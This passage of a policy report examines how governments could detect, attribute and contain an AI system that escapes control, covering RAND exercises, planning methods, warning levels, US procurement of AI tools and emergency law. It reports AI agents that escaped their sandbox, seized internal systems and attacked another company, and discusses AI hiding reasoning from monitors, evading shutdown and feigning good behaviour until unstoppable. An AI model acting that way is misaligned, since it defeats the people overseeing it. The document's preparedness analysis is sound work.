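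*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) links reporting more directly to containment. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in the case, including a near miss, would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could then coordinate an emergency response. But because the duty would begin with deployment, it might not have covered the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face attack.

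Governments have started to include AI in their general emergency plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing shows that the Chinese authorities take the danger seriously, but not that they can contain it.

Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an assessed chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. The national risk register treats AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible sudden emergency. In 2026 the government tested all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for flaws in the results. Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment the only current British route to preparing for an acute AI crisis, and no department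 is yet responsible for working out what such a crisis would require.

In June 2024 the US cyber agency, CISA, held its first tabletop exercise on AI, in which participants talked through an invented security incident. RAND has since rehearsed a much harder problem, an AI system that has escaped its operators.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran the same two-hour exercise with four groups over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

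In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

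Attribution mattered most in the first half of the exercise. Participants who suspected China wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, which would hardly be possible while treating China as the attacker. A table of invented losses illustrates how valuable it might be to know who was responsible.

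| Response | Loss if China attacked | Loss if an AI system acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for conflict with China | 40 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 20 |

If the two explanations are equally likely, preparing for conflict has an expected loss of 70 and cooperation one of 50, so the officials should cooperate. If they could find out who was responsible before choosing, their expected loss would fall from 50 to 30 (half of 40 plus half of 20). They should therefore wait for attribution only if the delay would add less than 20 to their expected loss. The participants identified several measures that need not wait because they would help regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

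Participants were much less sure how to shut anything down. They wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but nobody had a list of which machines were in use or which were vulnerable. Private companies own most of them, and some come from abroad. A software switch might not work on a machine the attacker already controlled, so some suggested building physical switches into the hardware. For the second half, participants also wanted backup systems, communications that a rogue AI could not compromise, and a back channel to China that already existed. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

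They disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, since some thought this could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The participants concluded that the United States had not done the planning for such an attack. Their judgement of existing plans is credible because some of them had held senior posts in the departments concerned, but current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The exercises also provide little evidence on whether the missing capabilities would have helped. Participants never had to attribute the attack because the organisers told them the answer, and nobody tested their proposed shutdown against an opponent. RAND planned a better test, with further runs in which participants would have some of the tools they had asked for.

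### How capability-based planning works

A single scenario can also mislead planners. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for a virus that spreads before people have symptoms. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism. To avoid this problem, Mengesha and colleagues propose looking for capabilities that would be useful in many different crises.

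The planners begin by building a library of scenarios. The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each class they fixed three yes-or-no questions in advance. For loss of control, they asked whether a few organisations or many have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, they take the most severe. Choosing the questions still takes judgement, but anyone can see the choice and object to it.

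They then list 65 capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target. For example, pairing "contain" with "deployment" means cutting off AI systems already in use.

Next, they rate each capability against each scenario. Raters find the earliest point in the story at which the government needs the capability, would know it and agree to act, and could reach the target. They answer three questions:

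- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score its effectiveness from 1 to 3, where 3 means a major effect on the crisis, and its side effects on the same scale, where 3 means severe harm to other people.

Finally, the planners apply a decision rule. Under a "no-regret" rule, they count the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects. Under a "decisive-only" rule, they count only those in which it changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects. Under a "do-no-harm" rule, they count those in which it is at least partly effective and its only downsides are the money and effort it takes. In this invented example with four scenarios, the choice of rule matters a great deal.

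| | Joint action with allies | Cutting off computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where it meets a need | 4 | 2 |
| Effectiveness there | 2 | 3 |
| Side effects there | 1 | 2 |
| Share of scenarios, no-regret | 100% | 50% |
| Share of scenarios, decisive-only | 0% | 50% |
| Share of scenarios, do-no-harm | 100% | 0% |

### The pilot, and the problem of 12 out of 13

The researchers have tried the method on a small scale. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They describe the results as illustrative.

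Coordination did best, with mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranking near the top under almost every rule. The researchers take this as a sign that a government could start with coordination before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

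The agreement between the other rules is weaker evidence than it seems. All of them require a capability to be at least partly effective, so one generous score raises a capability's rank under every rule. Broad capabilities also rank higher under these rules, and "mobilise institutions" is so general that it would be useful in almost any emergency. A government that followed the ranking would probably not waste its money, but it might get better at coordinating institutions and still be unable to switch off an AI system that was out of control.

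The most worrying result is that, in at least one loss-of-control scenario, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Perfecting one of them, such as detection, would raise this to just 31% (0.9¹¹). To reach 90% overall, each would have to work more than 99% of the time. By this reasoning, an excellent AI tool for one function would add little unless the government also improved the others.

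The calculation is probably too pessimistic. A response that lacks one element may go badly without failing completely, and responders often find substitutes that planners did not expect. The figure of 12 is also the highest for any scenario, and it depends on the judgement of one or two raters. But the pilot is optimistic in assuming that a government will act in good faith as soon as it knows it should. The committee in Valencia sent its alert more than an hour after it had most of what it needed to do so.

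The researchers also judged that governments could improvise less in a loss of control than in a cyberattack or a biological attack, where existing agencies do some of the work. They estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. The method does not determine when a government should start building what it lacks.

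### What AI could do, and what it could not

| Function | What AI tools could contribute | What needs legal power or prior agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search logs and network traffic for signs of an escape | Access to the records of developers and cloud companies |
| Attribute | Reconstruct events and match evidence from different victims | Permission to combine the evidence, and a finding that other countries accept |
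| Contain | Look for copies, write software fixes and predict what a shutdown would disrupt | Orders to private companies, switches installed beforehand and help from abroad |
| Coordinate | Translate, summarise and track who has done what | A lead agency, emergency contacts and draft agreements |

Current AI is strongest at detection but, as with the Medicare breach, companies hold most of the records it would need. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, suggests that outside monitors watch how public AI services behave, much as financial regulators watch markets. Such monitoring could reveal strange behaviour in a released product, but not in a model its developer is still testing.

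Officials also have to agree on what counts as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) sets out seven indicators and five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen any indicator. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place because it began in a controlled test (level 1) but reached another company's working systems (at least level 2). Officials would want to settle such cases before an important decision depends on them. In April 2026, Francesca Gomez and colleagues addressed the same problem at the international level in a paper on the criteria, triggers and thresholds for escalating an AI incident.

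AI can greatly speed up attribution by sorting evidence, but a government that accuses or clears another country needs others to believe the finding. Chatham House cites the contested origins of Covid-19 as an example of how disagreement over a cause can undermine cooperation. In a crisis caused by AI, a finding based on an AI system's analysis might be especially hard to accept unless investigators could check it against independent records.

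Containment is the least developed function. Vermeer, one of the researchers behind RAND's exercises, reviewed the technical options in November 2025 and concluded that existing tools were unlikely to stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He regards one proposal, releasing another AI to hunt it down, as speculative and warns that people might lose control of that AI too. Chatham House wants developers to build shutdown switches and automatic "circuit breakers" into their systems. These could help while the model is still on its developer's computers, but a copy running elsewhere may no longer have them.

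The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a more encouraging case. The malicious software, which locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A cybersecurity researcher stopped it that evening by registering an internet address, without waiting for any government. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not come early enough. People who could act on their own authority were faster than the institutions above them. Unlike WannaCry, however, an AI system might respond to attempts to stop it.

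Coordination depends mostly on work that governments do before a crisis. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements now so that they are ready when a crisis comes. The United States drafted an amendment to phase down certain refrigerant gases years before other countries would accept it, and in 2016 they quickly adopted a version as the Kigali Amendment. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers with preset triggers and legal limits, and response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries. AI could help draft the agreements and keep contact lists up to date, but it could not make other governments respond.

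Some historical evidence suggests that building these networks early helps. Chatham House compares WannaCry with Covid-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–08, when central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had authority and shared an understanding of the problem. Mengesha and colleagues cite the study as showing that countries built their response networks during these crises, but its account of the financial crisis puts more weight on institutions that already existed. Both readings support preparation, though the study is mainly about when a crisis leads to lasting international rules, not how to stop the harm in time.

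### Hours, days or months

How much time a government has determines which of these preparations matter.

| Time available | Example | What would limit the response | Where AI tools might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | A model copies itself to outside computers | Whether someone already has the authority and the means to cut it off | Raising the alarm and carrying out a prearranged cut-off |
| Days | RAND's invented attack | Attribution, and agreement with companies and other countries | Analysing evidence and comparing options |
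| Months | A series of worrying incidents in testing | Willingness to act on ambiguous signs | Collecting incidents and showing trends |

The hardest case is an AI system that seeks control and rapidly improves itself by rewriting its own methods, with each improvement making the next one faster. If it understood that people would stop it once they knew its aim, it would have good reason to behave well until they no longer could. The Institute for Security and Technology's list of worrying AI behaviours includes hiding reasoning from monitoring tools, getting around shutdown mechanisms and changing behaviour to evade evaluation. By the time such a system acted openly, it might have copies in many countries, and Vermeer's review suggests that no available tool would reliably remove them. Many of RAND's participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible at that stage.

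On this view, the speed of a government's institutions hardly matters, because the system might win within an hour. Governments would do better to work on preventing such a system from being built or from escaping containment than on making decisions faster.

Others expect more warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, also from February 2026, says that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, and quotes Hemingway: "Gradually, and then suddenly." The events of 2026 give this view some support. An OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A system trying to improve itself would also probably need a lot of computing power for some time, and large data centres are easy to find and can have their electricity turned off.

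The two views differ mainly on how much time there would be between the first usable warning and the last moment when a shutdown would still work. Faster institutions help only if that time is long enough for the new response but too short for the old one. In this invented example, the time has a 30% chance of being less than a day, a 40% chance of being between 1 and 31 days (with every length equally likely), and a 30% chance of being several months. The table assumes that a response in time always succeeds.

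| Response | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 58% |
| 7.7 days, with better tools for noticing and assessing | 61% |
| 1 day, with authority and plans agreed beforehand | 70% |

Faster decisions help here, and prior agreement adds four times as much as better analysis. But in the remaining 30% of cases, no human decision would be fast enough. No one has data that would settle that figure, and someone who puts it at 90% rather than 5% will reasonably think the whole effort is marginal.

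The argument from early warnings raises a difficulty for its supporters. If the warning period starts with the first odd behaviour in a test, governments may have months, and their main problem becomes recognising an ambiguous sign and accepting the expense of acting on it, rather than speed. OpenAI failed to do this in June. A system deliberately hiding would give fewer signs, and perhaps none that looked urgent.

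In the cases that last an hour, a government can rely only on decisions it has already made. For example, it could require developers to run their most capable models on isolated computers, or to install a cut-off that works without a human decision. But even rare false alarms would add up, as with the smoke-detecting cameras. If one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, hourly checks of 50 data centres would shut one down about four times a year. An attacker might also set off the alarm on purpose. Officials would be more willing to accept these risks if hospitals and power companies could keep working through a shutdown, so backup systems for them are part of containment too.

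Some losses of control may happen too slowly to set off any alarm. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) describes people handing more and more decisions to machines for convenience, with no "clear, dramatic moment" at which they lose the ability to decide for themselves. In that case, being able to respond faster would not help a government, because no event would prompt it to respond. It would have to check at fixed intervals whether its staff could still do the work and overrule the software without help.

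## How an AI tool gets approved for US government use

Many of the AI tools that might help in a crisis are already on sale, but a US official can't simply subscribe to one and start entering government data. The agency first needs a contract, a security review of the cloud service that runs the tool, and a formal decision by one of its officials to accept the remaining risk. Classified work also requires approvals for computers, buildings and staff. The government has made cloud service reviews much faster since 2025, but new contracts, clearances and connections to agency data can still take months or years.

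### One product's route to a civilian network

ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations, is a useful example because the government gave it priority. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide it to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer for its Claude models, and Google charged 47 cents. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, negotiated these deals under its OneGov programme, so an agency could order a chatbot without bargaining over the price.

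A new contract takes far longer. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, that approval alone can take up to a year, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

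The next step is FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services handling unclassified government information. An outside assessor tests the supplier's safeguards, such as how it controls logins and repairs software flaws, and FedRAMP checks the results. Agencies can then reuse the evidence instead of each starting again. The review has three main levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm the loss or exposure of the data would do. In July 2025 GAO reported that the length of these reviews had delayed officials at GSA, NASA and Veterans Affairs in acquiring generative AI.

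On 18 August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) opened a fast track for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. A supplier had to show demand from at least five large agencies or have the backing of the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete the Low review by early November. OpenAI (2026) announced that the product had reached Moderate, the level of most services on FedRAMP's list, on 27 April 2026. By then the cheap contract had been available for more than eight months.

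The agency must then decide for itself. A senior official reads the FedRAMP evidence, considers which data and systems the tool will have access to, and signs a security authorisation, which formally accepts the risk of running it on the agency's network. Using ChatGPT to summarise published reports is much less risky than connecting it to benefit records. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, quotes a FedRAMP official who says that the programme's certification is "not a blanket approval" for any use the government likes. Fitzgerald, who works for Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, estimates that under the older system even a large supplier could need 12 to 18 months or more to get its first agency authorisation.

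### What FedRAMP 20x changed

Under the older system, a supplier wrote a security plan with 17 appendices, found an agency to sponsor it, and repeated much of the assessment every year. FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, drops the sponsor requirement and replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. For example, software can check every day whether all administrators use two-step login and send agencies the result in a machine-readable format.

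GSA (2025) said that authorisations were taking over a year on average in mid-2024, and Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports the agency's later estimate of about five weeks. Most of this improvement cannot have come from 20x. FedRAMP's *Timeline* counts 144 authorisations in the financial year that ended in September 2025 and lists only 12 from the first 20x pilot. Even if the total includes all 12, 92% came through the older process, where reviewers had worked through a backlog.

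FedRAMP (2025) also counted its reported time of 30 days or less from the day the supplier submitted its documents, which leaves out preparation. A company that spent eleven months preparing and one month under review would appear in the figures as one month, but a government estimating how soon it could use a new product would need to count all twelve.

The Moderate pilot gives some idea of what happens with harder cases. A government shutdown delayed its start until November 2025, and the first authorisations came 108 days after it opened, on 6 March 2026. By late April, 8 of the 14 services that applied had passed. In June FedRAMP published its first full set of rules for 20x, and it expects to replace them every year. The rules renamed the Low level Class B, Moderate Class C and High Class D. Applications for Classes B and C opened on 31 August. The first service to meet the full Class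 C rules, from the AI search company Perplexity, was certified 59 days later.

There is still no 20x route to Class D, the level that systems for law enforcement and emergency services often need. A supplier that wants Class D approval has to use the older process, which will stop taking new applications in June 2027. The reform has therefore helped AI office assistants first, and some of the tools most relevant to emergencies will have to wait to benefit from it.

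In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), 15 of 24 agencies reported trouble obtaining authorised cloud services, and 15 said outdated purchasing rules hindered them. Those rules still do not define cloud computing, and their definition of information technology is 20 years old. The auditors did most of this work before the 2025 changes, so the results are better evidence of the old problem than of how well 20x has solved it.

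### What M-25-22 requires of buyers

Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets out how civilian agencies should buy AI. Before buying, an agency should research the market and bring together people who understand the technology, security, privacy, law and budgets. The contract should settle who owns the data and the results, whether the supplier may use government data, and how the agency could move to another product. The budget office encourages agencies to test a system before they sign. An official must grant a security authorisation before anyone uses the system, and the agency must keep checking its performance once it is in use.

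Two tools at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show why these terms matter in a disaster. One used aerial images to find damaged buildings, much like the software tried in Rolling Fork. FEMA had not obtained the necessary data rights, so it couldn't share the results with the state officials and federal partners who would have used them. The other tool helped communities write plans for reducing damage from future disasters. A new contract would have taken too long for FEMA to meet its deadlines, so it used an existing one that did not let it require testing after the purchase. By February 2026 the agency had retired both tools.

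The auditors found that none of the four agencies they examined systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. FEMA staff, for instance, noticed that the damage software confused types of dwelling, but they didn't document this for colleagues elsewhere. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Until they do, an official buying a tool in a hurry may repeat a mistake someone in another office already made.

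### The route to a classified network

FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. The Defense Department adds its own scale of impact levels, which determine what data a cloud service may hold.

| Impact level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personal or export-controlled data |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including data for national security systems |
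| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Services for Top Secret work go through separate approvals. At level 6, the supplier has to run its model on computers cut off from the public internet, so the version of ChatGPT that passed FedRAMP Moderate could not be used there as it was. Someone has to install the model inside the protected network, update it there, and connect it to classified data. The America First Policy Institute reports that a shortage of computing power for classified work holds back adoption.

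The people involved need clearances too. A background check for Top Secret access took about eight months in 2025. The company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work, and an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Rooms that hold the most sensitive material need their own approval.

An AI company can avoid some of these delays by working through a contractor that already has cleared staff and approved computers. For example, the Defense Department got access to Anthropic's Claude through its contract with the software company Palantir. This is quicker, but the agency then depends on two companies instead of one.

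Pentagon budget rules add further delay. The department has to label its spending as research, procurement or maintenance, but commercial software involves all three because the supplier keeps improving a product already in use. The institute says disputes over the right label routinely delay software purchases for months. A pilot scheme has let the department use a single budget for some software since 2019.

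The durations for each step are hard to compare because they start and stop at different points.

| Step | Reported duration | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Up to 2 years | A new contract at Veterans Affairs |
| FedRAMP review | About 5 weeks | From submission, without preparation |
| FedRAMP Moderate on the AI fast track | 252 days | From the opening of the fast track to ChatGPT Enterprise's approval |
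| Agency security authorisation | 12 to 18 months or more | A supplier's whole route to its first authorisation under the older system |
| Top Secret clearance | About 8 months | One person's background check |

### Wider access, and who uses it

GSA's USAi platform also makes it easier for agencies to try several models by offering chatbots from different companies in one place. GSA tests the models for reliability, limits what the suppliers can do with conversations, and pays by use because it expects most employees to use the service lightly. A small agency with no AI specialists can benefit from this work, but it still has to connect its own data and decide which tasks are suitable.

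The military's equivalent, GenAI.mil, opened at impact level 5 in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon said in February 2026 that more than a million people had used it, roughly a third of the department's workforce, including contractors. That is very fast adoption for a federal computer system. But the count includes anyone who has logged in once, so it doesn't measure how many people rely on the service or would know how to use it in an emergency.

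*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, analyzes the lists of AI uses that agencies publish. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees accounted for 76% of these uses and averaged 211 each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. Among the uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, nearly 60% had not moved past the pilot stage.

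These lists leave out the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies, and the agencies that do report decide for themselves what counts. Some listed the same tool several times. A chatbot with 50,000 users and a program with one user may each count as a single use. The lists are therefore a better guide to where agencies are experimenting with AI than to how much work it does.

Brookings names four main obstacles: too few technical staff, a culture that discourages risk, difficulties with procurement and funding, and public distrust. Fewer than 3% of the federal government's technical job advertisements since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The government had hired many of its AI specialists shortly before the staff cuts of 2025, when recent hires were easiest to dismiss, though nobody knows how many left. Agencies also begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes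 available, while the market changes so quickly that a pilot may be obsolete before it ends.

People who had expanded successful pilots often credited a supervisor who gave them room to experiment. Procurement reform alone may therefore not be enough to get AI tools used. An agency could have a cheap contract and an approved product and still not use the product because no manager wanted to be responsible if it failed. US intelligence agencies treated their prediction market in much the same way.

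### What emergency routes can skip

When a need is urgent and delay would seriously harm the government, American purchasing law lets an agency limit competition to a few suppliers, or even one. The agency can write the justification after signing the contract, which normally lasts no more than a year. This exception removes much of the delay that competition causes, but the tool still needs the security authorisation.

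Some agencies can also use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon made them a default way to buy software in March 2025, and that July it used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements can be quicker to arrange and can attract companies that dislike federal accounting rules, but auditors warn that they reduce transparency and accountability. Many civilian agencies lack the authority to use them. *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, a k4i blog post summarizing the GAO audit, reports that the Department of Homeland Security lost this authority in October 2024 and was still trying to regain it a year later. FEMA and the cybersecurity agency CISA are part of that department, so two of the agencies most likely to need a tool urgently may lack one of the fastest ways to buy it.

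An official can shorten the security step by granting a temporary or conditional authorisation. It might allow 50 people to use a tool for 30 days with public information only. The Defense Department has an interim authorisation that permits testing but not normal operations. Officials can also grant some people temporary access to classified information before their background checks are complete.

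In the following invented example, an agency wants a tool whose cloud service already has FedRAMP certification, and takes the steps one after another.

| Step | Ordinary route (days) | Emergency route (days) | Prepared beforehand (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 120 | 5 | 0 |
| Agency security authorisation | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Connecting data | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Training | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 220 | 50 | 1 |

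The emergency route saves 170 days, but the tool still arrives too late for a crisis that lasts a week. Connecting data and training staff take 40 of the remaining 50 days, and no purchasing exception shortens them. The saving is proportionally smaller for classified work. If the supplier's engineers need clearances that take 240 days after the contract is signed, and the security authorisation proceeds at the same time, the ordinary route takes 120 + 240 + 30 + 10 = 400 days and the emergency route takes 285.

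A new tool could be running within a week and still lack useful data, because connecting data is difficult. This is partly because each agency has its own rules about who may see which data. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that privacy policy can prevent them from sharing information with other agencies.

Ten days of rushed training could also leave officials at the stage where Horowitz and Kahn found people most likely to trust AI too much.

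### Preparing a tool before the crisis

These delays matter for Vaintrob's suggestion that people outside government should prepare tools for agencies that fall behind. One reader of her essay objected that the government would still have to adopt such a tool during the crisis, which might take as long as building its own. The invented timings support this objection, since a finished tool that no agency has adopted is still 50 days from use, even with every shortcut.

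The best reply is that an agency can do most of the adoption work in advance. It can sign a contract that costs little until it places an order, authorise the tool for a few specified emergency uses, connect the data, and have staff practise with it several times a year. This reply is stronger now than when Vaintrob wrote, because FedRAMP 20x lets a supplier outside government get certified by itself, before any agency has agreed to sponsor it.

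The remaining steps need a willing agency, and preparation goes out of date as staff leave and data systems change. The supplier may also replace the model that officials tested with one that behaves differently. OpenAI adds features to its approved service by notifying the government of significant changes. This keeps the service current but does not show that a new model gives equally good advice, so an agency would have to repeat its own tests after each major update. The agency might also lose the supplier, as happened when the government broke with Anthropic within a year of signing a $1 agreement with the company.

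Preparing ahead is still much better than buying in a hurry. It works best for needs that officials can foresee, such as sorting emergency calls or searching network logs. If a crisis required an entirely new tool, only the contract and the general security work would be ready.

### What the gates are for

The security steps exist because a compromised tool could expose private records, feed officials false information, or give an attacker a way into government networks. When many agencies reuse one approval, a flaw that the reviewers miss may affect all of them. About ten weeks after ChatGPT Enterprise reached FedRAMP Moderate, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over one of its internal systems. Nothing suggests that the agents reached the service that federal agencies use, but the incident is a good reason to check a supplier's claims about its security.

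Supporters of 20x argue that automated checks are safer as well as faster. An annual assessment can miss a setting that someone changes the following week, while a daily test would catch it. This is plausible, and would mean the government gave up less security for speed than critics fear.

The weakness is that people still have to choose the right tests and read the results. Nextgov's *Navigating FedRAMP 20x and the continuous compliance imperative* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the new approach assumes industry knows best how to secure its own services. FedRAMP (2026) acknowledges that assessors in the Moderate pilot were unsure how deeply they should test. Agencies have also neglected the monitoring data they already receive. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that four agencies fully monitored only three of the eight cloud systems the auditors examined. A constant supply of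 new data will not help an agency that does not review it, though eight systems are too few to represent the whole government.

FedRAMP checks how well the supplier protects the service, not whether the model's forecasts are accurate or its advice is sensible. Officials at the federal standards institute, NIST, told GAO that no well-defined universal tests for AI exist. An AI agent can also be dangerous on a secure cloud, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Agencies are supposed to manage such risks themselves, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

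The cost-loss rule gives a rough way to decide when to skip a review. Suppose using a tool 60 days sooner has a benefit of 10, and a compromised tool would do 1,000 in harm, measured in the same units. Skipping the review is worthwhile only if the review has less than a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of preventing a compromise. In a severe crisis, the benefit of early use might be far more than 10, but a compromise would also do more harm, and an attacker would have a stronger reason to attempt one.

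A limited authorisation reduces the possible loss. If the agency lets the tool read only public information and keeps it away from other systems, a compromise might cause a loss of 50 instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises to 20%. In a fast-moving cyberattack, officials could reasonably let a new tool summarise public reports on the first day, but wait for a proper review before giving it access to the network it is meant to protect.

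## The law on emergency decisions made with AI

Approval to use an AI tool does not give officials the legal power to act on its advice. Suppose that at 14:00 a US cybersecurity agency's AI system reports that an AI model in a private data centre is copying itself to outside computers. The system recommends disconnecting the building from the internet, and at 14:20 the agency's director orders the owner to do so by 15:00. Hospitals that keep their records there lose access to them. If the owner goes to court, its lawyers will ask which law allowed the order and what the director had read before she gave it.

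### Who may order a disconnection

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it or that the president has lawfully passed on. No federal statute seems to give a civilian agency a general power to disconnect a private data centre because of an AI system inside it, although several existing powers come close.

| Power | Who holds it | Why it might not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency directives on federal information security | Secretary of Homeland Security | They cover only systems that civilian agencies run or that others run for them |
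| Grid security orders | Energy secretary, once the president has identified a grid emergency | They must protect the electricity grid, and they expire after 15 days |
| Closing wire communications facilities | President | The president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war |
| International economic emergency powers | President | They require a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property |
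| Temporary restraining order | A federal judge, at the government's request | The government needs a legal claim against someone, and a judge within the hour |

A state governor may have a better claim. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let a governor restrict movement or commandeer private property.

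Stretching an old law to fit a new emergency is risky because, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The quickest approach may be to phone the owner and ask, which needs no special power. But a company might fear that hospitals will sue if it disconnects them voluntarily, and might want a lawful order first, so unclear authority can delay even a company that wants to help.

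### Reasons that a court can check

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. The Supreme Court explained what counts as arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected most carmakers to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court ruled against the government, partly because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A court can reject the decision if the agency overlooks an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

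The disconnection order would be vulnerable in court if the director's only explanation was that the software recommended it with 90% confidence. She would need to explain what the network logs showed, why cutting the connection would stop the copying, and why she accepted the harm to the hospitals. *State Farm* suggests she should also explain why a smaller step, such as isolating the suspect machines, was not enough. This explanation fits on one page, and a court would probably expect less detail from an official who had only an hour to decide.

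An official who uses AI to make an emergency decision should write down her reasons at the time. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. Records matter even more when the advice comes from a language model. Jensen and colleagues found that such models often answer the same crisis question differently when asked again, so repeating the question a month later might produce a different recommendation. The agency therefore has to save the original question, the answer, the model's version and the data it used.

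Judges have reviewed decisions based on computer models before. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours, partly because the government had not explained how its model estimated the risk of crashes late in a long shift. A language model would be harder to explain, since even its developer cannot fully trace how it reaches an answer. An agency that used one could still describe how it had tested the model and what other evidence supported the recommendation.

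In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock brokers in Kansas City complained that the secretary of agriculture had set their maximum fees without reading the evidence or hearing their arguments. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence, but it allowed assistants to sift and summarise the material first. An AI summary could plausibly be allowed too, though no court seems to have settled the point. But a director who had read only the word "disconnect" would have a weak case. *Morgan* involved a law that required a full hearing, so it probably applies less strictly to an emergency order.

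When the same dispute came back in 1941, the Court said that judges should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. Challengers therefore depend mostly on documents, unless they have strong evidence of bad faith.

### The grants that officials cancelled with ChatGPT's help

A dispute over humanities grants gives some idea of what happens when a judge reviews reasons that AI helped to write. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth more than $100 million according to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created, helped choose which grants to cancel. CBS News reports that they admitted flagging grants without examining the applications.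 They also used ChatGPT to help write reasons for cancelling grants as diversity, equity and inclusion projects.

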